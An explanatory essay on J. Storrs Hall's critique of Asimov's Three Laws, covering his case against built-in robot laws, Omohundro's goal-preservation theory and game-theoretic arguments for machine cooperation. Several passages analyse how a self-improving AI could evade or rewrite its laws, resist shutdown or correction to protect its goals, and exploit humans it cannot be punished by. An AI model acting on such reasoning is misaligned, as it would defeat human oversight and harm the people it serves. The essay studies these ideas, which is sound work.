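# J. Storrs Hall's critique of Asimov's Three Laws and rule-based machine ethics

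## Who is J. Storrs Hall, and what are the Three Laws he criticises?

J. Storrs Hall is an American computer scientist and writer on nanotechnology. Since 2000 he has argued that people should give intelligent machines a conscience, meaning inborn moral machinery together with a moral code learned from a culture. In 2007 he contrasted this idea with the Three Laws of Robotics, the famous rules for robots in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. Hall thinks such laws would fail once machines become cleverer than their makers and can redesign themselves.

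The dispute belongs to machine ethics, the study of how intelligent machines should behave, rather than how people should use them. In rule-based machine ethics, designers write moral rules that the machine must follow whenever it acts. The philosopher Susan Anderson observed in 2008 that people who understand what machine ethics is about often reply that Asimov has already supplied an ideal set of rules. A reviewer of Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* repeats her remark and adds that Asimov meant the laws to generate stories, not to make moral decisions.

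### The Three Laws

The consultant Roger Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, traces the laws to 1940, when Asimov worked them out with the magazine editor John W. Campbell. Asimov had grown tired of the stock plot in which a robot turns on its creator. He wanted robots that were "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers", and engineers fit safety devices. The First Law appeared alone in the story "Liar!" in May 1941, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*, and all three followed in "Runaround" in March 1942. In substance they are:

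1. A robot may not injure a human being, nor let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey the orders that humans give it, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, so long as this does not conflict with the First or Second Law.

The exceptions in the second and third laws rank human safety first, then obedience, then self-preservation. A robot must therefore refuse an order to hurt someone, but as Clarke points out, it apparently must obey an order to take itself apart, because obedience ranks above survival. Asimov's robots cannot choose to break the laws the way a citizen can break a statute, because their manufacturers build the laws into the "positronic" brain, the fictional hardware that does a robot's thinking. In 1985 Asimov added a Zeroth Law above the other three. It protects humanity as a whole and can override the protection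 of any single person.

### A robot that walks in circles

In *Runaround* (Asimov, 1942), two engineers, Powell and Donovan, are on Mercury with an advanced robot called Speedy. The photocell banks that shield their station from the sun are failing, and only selenium can repair them. Donovan tells Speedy to fetch some from a pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later the robot has not returned, and Donovan's plot of its position shows it circling the pool. When the men ride out on two antiquated robots to call it back, Speedy recites Gilbert and Sullivan and runs off.

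Powell finds the cause in the laws themselves. Each law sets up a "potential" in the positronic brain, a push of a certain strength, and the stronger push decides what the robot does. Normally an order outweighs the push to avoid danger. But Speedy's makers had strengthened its Third Law because the model was very expensive, and Donovan thought the errand was routine, so he gave the order casually and the Second Law's push was weak.

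The pool is dangerous because carbon monoxide seeps from the ground there and corrodes iron. Under the Second Law, the order pushes Speedy forward with the same strength wherever he stands, while the Third Law pushes him back more strongly as he nears the danger. At a certain distance the two pushes are equal, and they return him to that distance whenever he moves closer or farther away. He ends up circling the pool, and the conflict disrupts the rest of his behaviour.

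Donovan proposes raising the danger. The men have their robots throw jars of oxalic acid, which gives off carbon monoxide in the heat, and Speedy moves. He drifts back once the gas thins, because the extra gas had only shifted the point of balance. Powell then walks out into the sunlight until he is too far from shelter to return alive. The old robot he had been riding comes after him, although its makers had forbidden it to move without a rider and Powell orders it to stay away. A moment later Speedy comes to his senses and carries Powell into the shade. Donovan sends Speedy to a different pool with orders to get the selenium at all costs, and he returns in 42 minutes.

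Speedy was not broken. As worded, the laws always put obedience above self-preservation, but a robot's brain weighs one against the other, and the weights depend on what the robot cost and how firmly someone gave the order. Clarke compares the result to Buridan's ass, the donkey in a philosophical example that starves between two equally attractive bales of hay.

In the story, the First Law breaks the deadlock and saves both men, but elsewhere in Asimov's fiction it causes trouble. Clarke describes a mind-reading robot that tells people what they want to hear because it counts hurt feelings as harm. He also describes robots whose makers had removed the clause about inaction. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a person, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then be free to let it fall. Asimov was glad of these gaps, and wrote that the laws held "just enough ambiguity" to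 keep supplying him with plots.

### Hall's route to machine ethics

Hall came to machine ethics from engineering. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists him at Rutgers University from 1977 to 1997, the last twelve years as a computer systems architect. He specialised in associative processing, in which a computer's memory finds an item by its content instead of its address, and received his doctorate for work on it in 1994.

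Some of Hall's other work at Rutgers is more relevant to machine ethics. He wrote a program that designed microprocessors from a description of the instructions they had to run, and in 2002 he and two colleagues received a patent on a method for producing optimised designs by computer. When he later spoke about AIs that help to create new technology, he mentioned his own work on automatic design and automatic programming. His chip-design program was far from an AI that could design its successor, but it gave him practical experience with automated design.

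Outside computing, he is best known for nanotechnology, the building of materials and machines at the scale of molecules. He invented the idea of "Utility Fog", a swarm of tiny robots that together would behave like a single adaptable material. He became a research fellow of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing in 1998 and co-founded the company Nanorex in 2004. In 2009 and 2010 he was president of the Foresight Institute, a Californian think tank that promotes nanotechnology and looks for ways to avoid its dangers. Its founder, Christine Peterson, said in the institute's *Nanotechnology Public Interest Group Appoints Dr. J. Storrs Hall President* (2009) that his expertise would let the organisation cover a wider range of coming technologies.

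### The essay of 2000

Long before that, in 2000, the Foresight Institute announced the final version of Hall's web essay on machine ethics, with a strong recommendation from its chairman, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. It asked readers whether Hall should expand the essay into a book.

In *Ethics for Machines*, Hall (2000) defines a machine unusually broadly, by its behaviour, so any program or working set of rules counts. His largest example is the United States government and legal system. An official recognises the facts that trigger a rule, and the system determines what happens next, much as a program acts when the "if" part of an instruction is true. Hall needs the broad definition because he is worried about corporations and governments as well as robots.

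He then explains why machines will need their own ethics. Until now, a machine's designer or operator has been responsible for what it does. Hall expects machines to start behaving in ways nobody fully foresees, because their behaviour will result from decisions by many people and eventually by other machines. Most of the essay is a theory of how human moral codes evolve, and he ends by urging us to build machines with consciences, if possible better ones than ours.

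Hall says little about Asimov in his 2000 essay. The First Law is its epigraph, but he does not discuss it. He later warns against basic instructions that force machines to treat humans as a special case, a description that fits the First Law, though he does not name it. He mentions Asimov favourably when he writes that people have been too complacent to think of building machines with consciences, "visionaries like Asimov to the contrary notwithstanding". Hall therefore treats Asimov here as someone who saw the need for such machines early, and it would be a mistake to cite the essay as his refutation of the Three Laws. Cambridge University Press reprinted it as *Ethics for Machines* (2011), a chapter of the collection *Machine Ethics*, with the same epigraph.

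### World models, utility functions and machines that redesign themselves

Hall reused the title for a lecture at a Terasem Movement colloquium in Florida on 10 December 2006. The lecture has a different text and does not mention Asimov, but it contains Hall's plainest account of how a machine makes choices.

In *Ethics for Machines*, Hall told his audience that programs of the day had only "artificial skills". He argued that the intelligent part of playing chess is learning how to play, which the programmers had done for a chess program. The people who built such a program are to blame for anything it does wrong. Hall expected that machines would truly learn within about ten years, and that they would come to understand the world in ways their creators did not.

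Hall borrowed a simple scheme from chess programs to reason about such machines. A *world model* W predicts the outcome W(*a*) of each possible action *a*, and a *utility function* U scores how good that outcome is. The machine calculates U(W(*a*)) for every action open to it and performs the one with the highest score. Hall conceded that the real world is too complicated for any mind to work exactly like this, but he used the scheme because he thought that real brains and algorithms approximate it.

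In these terms, Speedy's trouble is in the scoring, where the value of obeying and the value of staying intact cancel each other out. His world model is sound, since it represents the pool and its gas accurately.

A machine that learns can improve its world model by something like science: it gathers facts, forms theories and keeps those that predict well. Hall saw no comparable way for it to improve its utility function, since it can only judge new values by its old ones. This problem is especially serious for *self-improving AI*, an AI that redesigns itself or designs its successors. Hall treated the two cases alike, because in both an existing mind decides what the next one will be like. He therefore looked for traits that would stay the same through every redesign, which he called invariants.

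Hall was working on several versions of this problem at the time. His curriculum vitae lists his paper "Self-improving AI: An Analysis", which he gave at a Dartmouth conference in July 2006 and published in *Minds & Machines* in 2007. It also lists a talk on machine ethics to the American Philosophical Association in December 2006.

### The critique of 2007 and after

Hall's direct criticism of the Three Laws appears in his book *Beyond AI: Creating the Conscience of the Machine*, published in May 2007. Most of its chapters concern the history and technology of AI, but a late one is called "Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics". Its section headings, as listed by the bookseller TextbookRush, include four objections: the laws would fail to do their job, they would do it too well, they would treat robots unfairly, and nobody is going to implement them. The chapter then turns to what Hall calls an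 "Asenian Architecture", with sections on the id, the ego and the superego, so it also seems to offer a design for a mind.

Hall partly agrees with Asimov even in this book. The next chapter, *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, has an epigraph from Asimov's *I, Robot*, which calls robots "a cleaner, better breed than we are", and Hall argues for much the same hope. He also defines conscience there and describes an AI without one as "a superhuman psychopath".

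On 9 September 2007, Hall gave a talk called "Asimov's Laws of Robotics: Revised" at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference about smarter-than-human AI. According to Singularity News' *Revising Asimov's Three Laws* (2007), Hall pointed out that Asimov's stories assume the laws are built into the robots' circuitry and that the robots do not improve themselves. He proposed replacing Asimov's laws with four of his own, the last taken from the Boy Scouts.

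In *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, the journalist Ronald Bailey (2007) reports Hall as saying that Asimov's whole point was that the laws were inadequate, a remark missing from the other report. If Bailey reported him correctly, Hall was criticising people who would use the laws as a blueprint, and he thought Asimov agreed with him. "Runaround" supports this reading of Asimov for the Second and Third Laws, but hardly for the First.

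The last text in the sequence is "Ethics for Self-Improving Machines", a twelve-page chapter Hall wrote for the 2011 Cambridge collection that also reprinted his first essay. Self-improvement is the ability he had found missing in Asimov's robots.

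## Why does Hall think built-in laws would fail?

Hall gave five arguments against building moral laws into intelligent machines. They come from his 2000 essay, his September 2007 Singularity Summit talk, and "The Age of Virtuous Machines", a chapter of *Beyond AI*. Two concern what a clever machine might do to its laws. The other three concern the limits of any written rule and the people who would have to install it.

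He could not simply appeal to Asimov. As late as 1981, Gizmodo points out, Asimov believed that the laws could actually work.

### Laws that a cleverer mind can get round

Hall thought that machines far more intelligent than people would escape instructions in their basic programming that forced them to treat humans as a special case. They would find a loophole, reinterpret the instructions or reprogram themselves. In 2000 he expected such machines to arrive soon after the first machines that equalled human intelligence. Humans would then be "the lower-order creatures", and their safety would depend on what the machines thought they owed to lesser beings.

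A machine that uses a loophole still obeys the letter of the law, like Asimov's robot with the heavy weight. A machine that reinterprets a law keeps the wording but changes what a word covers, for instance by deciding that only some people count as "human". A machine that reprograms itself removes the law. Only reprogramming requires access to the machine's own code, so locking the code would not fully answer Hall's critique.

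However, a machine that can get round a law may not want to, and Hall gives a motive only indirectly. He objected to instructions that favour humans and do nothing for machines, and he wanted an ethics "as valuable to them as it is for us". He also criticised the philosopher John Rawls, whose theory of justice people often use to defend redistributing wealth. Some futurists were counting on redistribution to feed humanity once robots did all the work. Hall replied that superintelligent beings would soon discard theories that were flawed and "obviously rigged for our benefit".

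He was therefore imagining a machine that already has its own interests or standards, judges a law by them and decides it is not worth obeying. That fear is reasonable if someone has added the law to a finished mind, but much less convincing if the law is one of the standards by which the machine judges everything else.

### Machines that rewrite themselves

In the 2007 talk, Hall added that Asimov's hardwired robots were the wrong model because real AI would be "software and wetware", meaning programs and brain-like biological material, according to Singularity News. According to Bailey's report, a very intelligent AI with access to its source code could change even fixed moral rules.

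A machine that can redesign itself could escape its laws whether they are stored in circuits or in software. Engineers could put a rule on a chip that no program can alter, but the machine could design a successor without the chip. Hall mentions this route in his chapter, where he describes a common worry that AIs "might simply program their successors without them", meaning the constraints their makers had given them.

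When Hall wrote *Self-improving AI* (2007), people disagreed about whether machines could improve themselves without limit. The paper examined the view that they could not, whose supporters spoke of a "bootstrap fallacy" and could point to decades of failures. AM and Eurisko, programs by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, came closest to the kind of learning people hoped for, but then stopped making progress. Critics also argued that any effective learner must be biased towards certain kinds of answer, which limits what it can learn.

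Hall replied that the same difficulty should have stopped biological evolution at single-celled life, but it did not. He found science an even more persuasive example. Each scientist has a limited memory and lifespan, yet Hall could see no upper bound on what the scientific community can learn. He argued that if engineers can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that works like that community.

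Hall's case against built-in laws doesn't require long-term self-improvement, because a single competent edit is enough to delete a law. But long-term self-improvement makes losing a law more likely, since the law has to survive every redesign. If each redesign independently has a 99 percent chance of preserving the law, the law has only about a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred redesigns. A simple mistake could cause the loss, so this version of the argument does not assume that the machine wants to be free of its laws.

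### Omohundro's reply: a machine would guard its goals

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company was working on self-improving AI, spoke at the same summit on the same day as Hall. His theory challenges the idea that a machine would throw its laws away, though he was not answering Hall.

Omohundro explained in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007) that a self-improving AI will look for habits that waste its resources. For example, someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley could drive in circles forever and gain nothing. He argued that by removing such flaws, any self-improving system comes to resemble the rational agent of economics, which keeps its utility function separate from its beliefs about the world.

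An agent of this kind uses its present utility function to judge every action, including changing that function. If the function changed, the agent would later do things it now considers very bad. Omohundro therefore expected it to protect its utility function in every way it could, such as by making copies and locking them away.

Hall's own scheme, in which a machine picks the action *a* with the highest score U(W(*a*)), shows where the two men differ. There are two places to put a law:

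- **The law is a filter outside U.** The machine may choose only from the actions that the law permits. If it removes the filter, it can still choose any of those actions and gains some new ones. Its best available score can then only stay the same or rise, so it has a reason to remove the law, or at least none to keep it.
- **The law is part of U.** Suppose the machine considers replacing U with a new function V, which would lead it to choose some action *b*. It must judge that prospect by its present function, and U(W(*b*)) can never be higher than the best score it could reach by keeping U. The change gains it nothing and will usually cost it something.

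Hall's arguments about evasion and self-improvement are strong against a law that filters a robot's actions, but weak against one that is part of its utility function. Asimov's laws look more like part of the utility function. The pushes from the laws determine the robot Speedy's behaviour, rather than holding him back from something else he wants to do.

Hall had come close to Omohundro's view in his December 2006 lecture. He said that a learning machine can judge good and bad only by its old utility function, and he worried that its values would therefore fail to grow. Nine months later, he warned that a machine could edit away its moral rules. These two claims are compatible only if the rules are not the machine's values.

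If Omohundro is right, the main danger is that people will state the laws wrongly and the machine will keep them. He compared this to stories about genies, in which people get exactly what they asked for and regret it. He expected that even a chess program would resist being switched off, although nobody had programmed it to, because it wins no games while it is off. His theory suggests that a robot whose goal is the First Law would have a similar reason to survive, since it cannot protect anyone once dismantled. An order to take itself apart falls under the Second Law, which ranks below the First, so the robot could refuse it even though Asimov ranked obedience above self-preservation. It could refuse an order to correct the First Law on the same grounds.

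Omohundro's argument has limits too. He described these tendencies as drives, which an explicit goal can override, though the system loses something by doing so. In a summary accompanying his *Foresight Vision Talk* (2007), he acknowledged that some exceptional systems would want to modify their utility functions. The argument also applies best to a machine that is already close to perfectly rational. Omohundro told his audience about a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper every day for a month, and Speedy, circling the pool for hours, is similarly stuck. A self-improving Speedy would have good reason to remove the deadlock, but could do so only by changing the laws' relative weights.

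Hall's best reply comes from the 2006 lecture, where he quoted the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who asked what fellow-feeling a greatly expanded mind could have with the one it started as. Hall argued that a mind's understanding may change so much that the concepts it uses to judge good and bad no longer apply. A machine could preserve the sentence "do not harm humans" perfectly while its idea of a human, or of harm, changed with its world model. It would then stop doing what its makers meant without trying to evade the law.

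None of this is a reason to prefer a conscience to a set of laws. In his 2007 chapter, Hall writes that the people who feared self-improving AI expected it to remove "any conscience or other constraint". He had answered this fear in 2000 by arguing that intelligent machines would see the value of a conscience and be grateful for it, so his case for the conscience depends on what such machines would want.

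### Hammurabi and Enron

Hall's next argument applies whatever the machine wants. According to Singularity News, he asked his audience how anyone could write a law for an environment they cannot predict. It would be like Hammurabi, who ruled Babylon in the eighteenth century BC, writing laws that anticipated the Enron scandal. Enron was an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after using misleading accounts to hide its debts.

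Bailey objected that Hammurabi's code did cover commercial fraud. Under rule 265, a herdsman who misreported the growth of the flock in his care, or sold the animals, had to repay the owner ten times the loss. This is closer to Enron than Hall's joke suggests, since Enron's managers also misreported the state of other people's property.

Still, the rule mentions only herdsmen, cattle and sheep. To apply it to Enron, a judge would have to see that an executive is like a herdsman and a set of accounts like a count of lambs. Hammurabi foresaw the type of wrong but not this case, so someone who understands the rule's purpose has to connect the two. Bailey's example therefore weakens Hall's claim about foresight but supports his view that rules need judgement.

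The argument also fits some rules better than others. Hall concluded that laws for machines must be much more abstract and flexible, but the Three Laws are already very abstract. The word "injure" covers weapons and poisons that Asimov had never heard of. The laws cause trouble mostly because they are vague, as when the mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm. Hall had also written in 2000 that much of what ancient moral codes deal with has not changed since the Pharaohs, which is in some tension with his comparison.

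Bailey thought that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute that organised the summit, had made a similar point. Yudkowsky asked what values the ancient Greeks would have given their AIs, and Bailey added that such machines would surely have vetoed a civilisation that outlawed slavery and gave women rights. But this is a different problem, because the Greeks could have foreseen every case and still given the wrong answer about slavery. Such mistakes are most dangerous if Omohundro is right that machines will protect the values they start with.

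### "Formalist float"

Hall's fourth argument is about why more rules can't easily replace judgement. In "The Age of Virtuous Machines", he says that people constantly create new rules for new situations and sometimes write them down. People also have "a deeper ability to interpret them in real-world situations to avoid formalist float". He thought this connected understanding was the most important ability AI lacked.

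Hall uses the term "formalist float" for a general problem in AI. In a 2014 reader's review of Hall's *Beyond AI*, Anthony Berglas describes it as the gap between a naive symbolic description of a problem and the much deeper, partly non-symbolic description needed to solve it. Berglas adds that Hall blames this gap for the failure of much traditional AI research.

In a program with the rule "if an action injures a human, do not do it", the words "injures" and "human" are just labels until something else connects them to what the program's sensors detect. The rule's effect depends entirely on whether the program counts a surgeon's cut as an injury, or a shape under a blanket as a person, but the rule doesn't help it decide. Adding more rules would add more words with the same problem. A second reviewer of *Beyond AI*, writing on LibraryThing in 2010, compares code to a frozen snapshot of the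 system it describes. A rule that fitted the world when someone wrote it can gradually stop fitting as the world changes.

This is a strong objection to giving rules to a machine that does not understand them, but it does not rule out written rules for one that does. Asimov's robots hold conversations and follow casually worded orders, so their makers have already solved most of the problem of interpreting rules. A machine with a conscience would have to solve a similar problem, because it would need to recognise harm before it could care about it. Hall makes interpretation part of the design, which is an advantage over relying on written laws, because a designer who does that may assume the machine will interpret them correctly.

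Hall's worry about reinterpretation strengthens the argument. A machine that understands too little will apply its laws blindly and is bound to fail. One that understands a great deal can find readings that suit it, but it will twist its laws only if they obstruct some other goal it has.

Hall's 2000 essay also contains evidence that written rules can be safer than the judgement of a single powerful mind. In it, he treats governments as machines made of rules and complains that bureaucracies are as short of common sense as computer programs. Yet he says that the most murderous governments of the twentieth century were those under the personal control of men such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao, while liberal democracies, which worked more like autonomous machines, were "significantly less evil". But democracies also have judges to interpret their rules and legislators to change them, so the comparison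 does not show that rules would work without anyone to interpret them.

### Who would install the laws?

Even perfect laws would be useless if nobody built them in. Hall noted in his chapter that the military and corporations were paying for much of the most advanced AI research. He wrote that armies would hate the idea of a machine that questions its orders on moral grounds, and that companies would mainly want their machines to make money. He concluded that these developers would not adopt any universal benevolent rules such as the Three Laws, and that AIs would instead have many different goals. He thought someone would almost certainly build a superhuman AI without a conscience, probably within two decades.

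Asimov's stories lend this some support. The company that strengthened Speedy's Third Law also made the robots without the clause about inaction. It accepted the laws in general but altered them when that suited its business. Real developers would probably object to some of the laws more than others. An army might welcome the Second Law, which makes robots obedient, and the Third, which protects costly equipment, but it would object to the First Law and to its priority over the other two.

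But developers do not always get to choose. Hall told the summit that companies submit to audits because the law requires them, and a government could require AI safeguards in the same way. His argument is a prediction about what developers will do if left to choose, and it does not show that the laws would fail in machines that had them.

The argument is also awkward for Hall because he wants to give machines a conscience. A robot under the Three Laws refuses an order only when it would lead to harm, while a robot with a conscience is meant to refuse orders on moral grounds more generally. A general who rejected Asimov's robot would therefore have even more reason to reject Hall's.

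## What does Hall want instead of laws, and would it last?

In 2000 Hall described how he thought the human conscience works and proposed building something like it into machines instead of laws. In 2006 and 2007 he asked what would keep a machine moral while it redesigned itself, and his answer relied less on rules and more on self-interest.

### An instinct for learning rules

In his 2000 essay, Hall observes that most people never study moral philosophy but absorb moral rules much as they absorb the grammar of their first language, and then follow them without thinking. He treats it as widely accepted that the brain has structures for learning language, which limit how much languages can differ. He proposes a similar moral instinct, which prepares people to learn a moral code and sets broad limits on the codes they can learn. People who lack a suitable code can even create a workable one,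 just as people with no common language create a pidgin.

This theory has to explain why anyone would obey a rule against their own interest. Suppose a village has a taboo against fishing in spring. Each fisherman would catch more by ignoring it, and nobody knows that fish breed then. The village still eats better than its neighbours, who fish all year and run out. Hall thought many moral rules work like this, because what is best for each person can be bad for the group, and because people before modern science did not understand many effects of their actions.

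The rules could even arise at random. Groups with helpful rules grow, conquer their neighbours or attract imitators, and so the rules spread. Genes for following rules and punishing those who break them may spread too. A moral code can evolve only if it withstands self-interest and common sense for generations, so Hall thought right and wrong would have to feel like deep, universal truths. He also expected every code to contain some useless rules that survive because they do little harm.

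### Rules that nobody designed

Hall then imagines a people who replace their inherited rules with the general principle of doing whatever best advances everyone's prosperity and security. He expects this to go badly because humans have the mental equipment for following rules but not for working out which actions would best achieve that goal. Historically, he writes, "the codes are smarter than the people are", because the codes evolved to handle long-term effects that people did not understand. When people revise their own code, they start by making it fit their self-interest.

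Hall therefore objects to rules written by designers, not to rules as such. A conscience also contains rules, which its owner is meant to obey even when they seem foolish. Hall complained that corporations have no "ethical organs" that would make them learn and obey the ordinary standards of their society. The roboticist Hans Moravec had suggested that future robot corporations would keep time-tested principles at their core while everything else about them changed. Moravec called this core a constitution, and Hall said he might call it a conscience.

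Hall thought that AIs would eventually evolve consciences without our help, but only after many societies of AIs had died out because they spent too much time fighting. He preferred to build the conscience in, which would save time but also skip the long trial that is supposed to make a code wise. A code that has worked among humans is still untested among machines that can copy themselves. Hall acknowledged part of this problem in his 2007 chapter, writing that the AIs' environment would differ significantly from ours.

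The AI developer Peter Voss raised a more basic objection in *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*, that Hall neither defines nor justifies "group dynamism", the goal his theory assumes. He also accused Hall of confusing description with prescription by moving from how moral codes arise to how we ought to behave.

Both objections are sound. Hall equates the general good with "the fitness or dynamism of the society", and his signs of a prosperous society include a large population and military power. By that standard, a moral code that helps an empire conquer its neighbours is a good one. Hall denies that his theory is purely relativistic, since it allows for good and bad codes, but he judges codes only by how well their societies do. That standard is not enough to support his conclusion that we have a duty to create machines morally superior to ourselves.

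Voss also criticised Hall for condemning self-interest and for neglecting the importance of intelligence to morality. Hall later came much closer to Voss's views on both points. In 2006 he made self-interest part of his design, and in 2007 he argued that people have become better mostly because they have become smarter.

### Values that a machine cannot test

As Hall said in his 2006 lecture, a learning machine can test its world model but not its utility function. Suppose a machine predicts that a bridge will carry ten tonnes, but the bridge collapses under eight. The machine can see that its world model was wrong and look for a better one. But if its utility function gives value to the bridge and none to the people on it, the machine could predict their deaths perfectly and still see nothing wrong. It would have to use that same utility function to decide whether to start caring about people.

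Hall wanted machines to grow morally as children do, and did not want to solve this problem by freezing their values. Children begin with a morality of "mine, mine, mine", he said, and make subtler judgements as they come to understand the world. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues similarly in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AIs should sometimes change their priorities in response to moral arguments, but that they should first be aligned, coherent and well tested. The hard part is telling moral growth from moral decay, because a machine that had stopped caring about people might also conclude that it had matured.

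Hall's solution was to look for invariants, or traits that survive redesign. He expected even the motives of future AIs to change "beyond current recognition", so he did not rely on Omohundro's idea that a machine would guard its original goals.

### Four traits that might survive

Hall's first invariant is a love of knowledge. A better world model helps a machine whatever its goals are, so it has no reason to make itself less curious.

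A long planning horizon is useful for the same reason. Early chess programs looked only a few moves ahead, so one might take a pawn with its queen and lose the queen on the next move. Hall argued that looking further ahead also encourages honesty, especially among other intelligent minds that are likely to discover a cheat. The machine doesn't need to foresee how they would catch it, since it could learn from experience that honesty usually serves it better. In his 2007 chapter, Hall adds that an AI with no fixed lifespan cannot expect to die before facing the consequences of its misdeeds.

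Hall expected self-interest to arise in machines through competition between designs. While human engineers choose which designs to copy, they select mainly for machines that work better. Once AIs help with the designing, an AI that promotes its own ideas will pass on more of them than one that does not. Hall thought this would happen whether or not people wanted it. But he also saw a benefit, because a machine that cares about its own future has a reason to behave well if others can punish it.

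The remaining trait is guaranteed trustworthiness. An AI could publish the source code of its utility function, which would let others check what it wants without learning everything it knows. AIs that trusted each other on this basis could quickly form cooperative groups.

However, the guarantee may last only until the machine next edits itself. Hall noticed this problem with emotions. A human desire for revenge deters attackers because people cannot simply switch it off, but a self-improving AI could delete its anger, so its anger would deter nobody. A published utility function has the same weakness unless others can keep checking it and have proof that the machine is running the published code.

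The traits Hall wants should last because they are useful for almost any goal, but for the same reason they do little to make a machine's goals good. A poisoner benefits from knowledge and planning as much as a doctor does. The traits will produce good behaviour only where it serves the machine's interests. Bailey reports that Omohundro used similar reasoning at the 2007 summit to predict drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. Omohundro treated the drive to acquire resources as a danger because it could put AIs in competition with humans.

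### Hall's replacement laws

At the same summit, Hall turned much of this into four new laws of robotics. According to Singularity News, they were:

1. A robot shall understand as much as possible, including "mimetic evolution".
2. A robot shall be open source.
3. A robot shall be economically sentient.
4. A robot shall have the twelve virtues of the Boy Scout Law, including kindness, loyalty and obedience, and do a good turn daily.

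Hall almost certainly said "memetic", although the report has "mimetic" and explains it using Aristotle's theory of imitation. Memetic evolution is the spread and competition of ideas, which his 2000 essay treats as the source of moral codes. He used "economically sentient" to mean that robots should appreciate the power of economics and let it guide their decisions. He compared the open-source law to corporate auditing, which lets outsiders see what motivates a company by inspecting its accounts.

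The laws about understanding, openness and economics describe what kind of mind a robot should have, and they largely match Hall's invariants. But Hall gives no reason to think that a machine would find it useful to keep Scout virtues such as cheerfulness and reverence through many redesigns.

Obedience is an especially odd choice. Asimov ranked it below human safety, but Hall's list has no ranking, so a robot given a cruel order must decide whether to be obedient or kind. In his chapter of the same year, Hall suggested leaving out the human tendency to let authority override morality, citing the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which ordinary people were willing to torture others because a scientist told them to. The fourth law makes sense only if the robot already has a conscience that can judge when to obey.

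### Why cooperation pays among equals

To show that a self-interested machine could have reason to be moral, Hall turned to the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Axelrod ran computer tournaments in which small programs played the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each of two players chooses to cooperate or cheat. The usual payoffs are:

| Your choice | The other player cooperates | The other player cheats |
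|---|---:|---:|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Cheat | 5 | 1 |

You score more by cheating whatever the other player does. Yet if you both cheat, you get 1 each instead of 3.

The situation changes when the same players meet repeatedly. A strategy called tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and score 30 each. Two players who always cheat score 10 each. When tit-for-tat meets a player who always cheats, it scores 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 9. The cheat scores 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, for a total of 14.

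The cheat wins that match, but it can still do worse overall. Suppose a fraction *p* of the population plays tit-for-tat, everyone else always cheats, and players meet at random. The average scores are:

- Tit-for-tat: 30*p* + 9(1 − *p*) = 9 + 21*p*
- Constant cheating: 14*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 + 4*p*

Tit-for-tat does better than cheating when 17*p* is greater than 1, or when more than 1/17 of the population (about 6 percent) plays it. A lone tit-for-tat player among cheats does slightly worse than they do, scoring 9 points a match to their 10.

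Hall called the general pattern the "moral ladder". He said that in Axelrod's experiments the successful strategy was often slightly nicer than the population around it, while much nicer strategies were "eaten alive" if they arrived too early. He wanted AIs to know this from the start, so that they would look for trustworthy partners and cooperate with them. If cooperators can find each other, they can succeed even below the 6 percent threshold.

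The calculation holds only if nobody exploits the end of the game. Against tit-for-tat, a player who cooperates nine times and cheats in the last round scores 32 instead of 30, because there is no later round in which to retaliate. Hall's long-lived AIs would normally have no known last round, but an AI could create one by becoming so powerful that nobody could retaliate.

### A player that nobody can punish

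Suppose one player is that strong and cheats in every round. The weaker player cannot stop it from collecting the full 5 points each time. After ten rounds the stronger player has 50 points, compared with 30 for honest cooperation. After a hundred rounds the scores would be 500 and 300. Self-interest and a long planning horizon then both make cheating more attractive.

Hall saw this danger. In his 2007 chapter, he includes "inhomogeneity" in the "bad news" about AI, meaning that AIs might differ in ability much more than humans do. An early lead could help some of them gain resources, which "could negate the evolutionary pressure to reciprocal altruism".

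Hall expected about a decade to pass between the first general AIs that could improve themselves and AIs significantly more capable than humans. Early versions would be slow and full of bugs, and an AI working as a computer scientist would add only one researcher to a large field. He therefore thought no single person or group would control the transition.

Peter McCluskey, who reviewed *Beyond AI* on his blog in September 2007, praised Hall's use of game theory and evolution and said that the last five chapters should shame most professional philosophers. His biggest disappointment was that Hall recognised the risk of unequal power but dismissed it "thoughtlessly", calling the idea of one AI taking over the world "ludicrous". McCluskey accepted that some scenarios of very rapid progress were improbable, but he argued that AIs improving at different rates for long enough would also end up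 very unequal, which would make most of Hall's discussion of ethics irrelevant.

McCluskey's objection is even stronger when applied to humans. Hall expected AIs to surpass us, so even if they remained equal to one another, we would be the weaker players. Other AIs might punish one that robbed humans, as police do, but they would need a reason to care. If they could read its utility function, they might see that it cheated only humans and decide they could safely keep dealing with it.

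### Would the strong still trade with us?

Hall's main argument about unequal abilities comes from economics. The law of comparative advantage holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Hall's example, you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. In an eight-hour day, you make 64 widgets and Joe makes eight doohickeys, and you give him 12 widgets for all his doohickeys.

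You finish with 52 widgets and eight doohickeys, which would have taken you eight and a half hours to make alone. Joe has 12 widgets, which would have taken him 12 hours. Both of you gain because a doohickey takes you as long to make as two widgets but takes Joe only as long as one, and you trade at a rate between one and two widgets per doohickey. Hall concludes that AIs will still benefit from trading with us even if they become much more productive.

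The arithmetic is correct, but it compares trading with leaving Joe alone. If you took his doohickeys, you would have 64 widgets and eight doohickeys, which is 12 widgets better than trading, or an hour and a half of your work. You would therefore gain by taking them whenever you would lose less than that in doing so, and a party that nobody can punish may lose very little.

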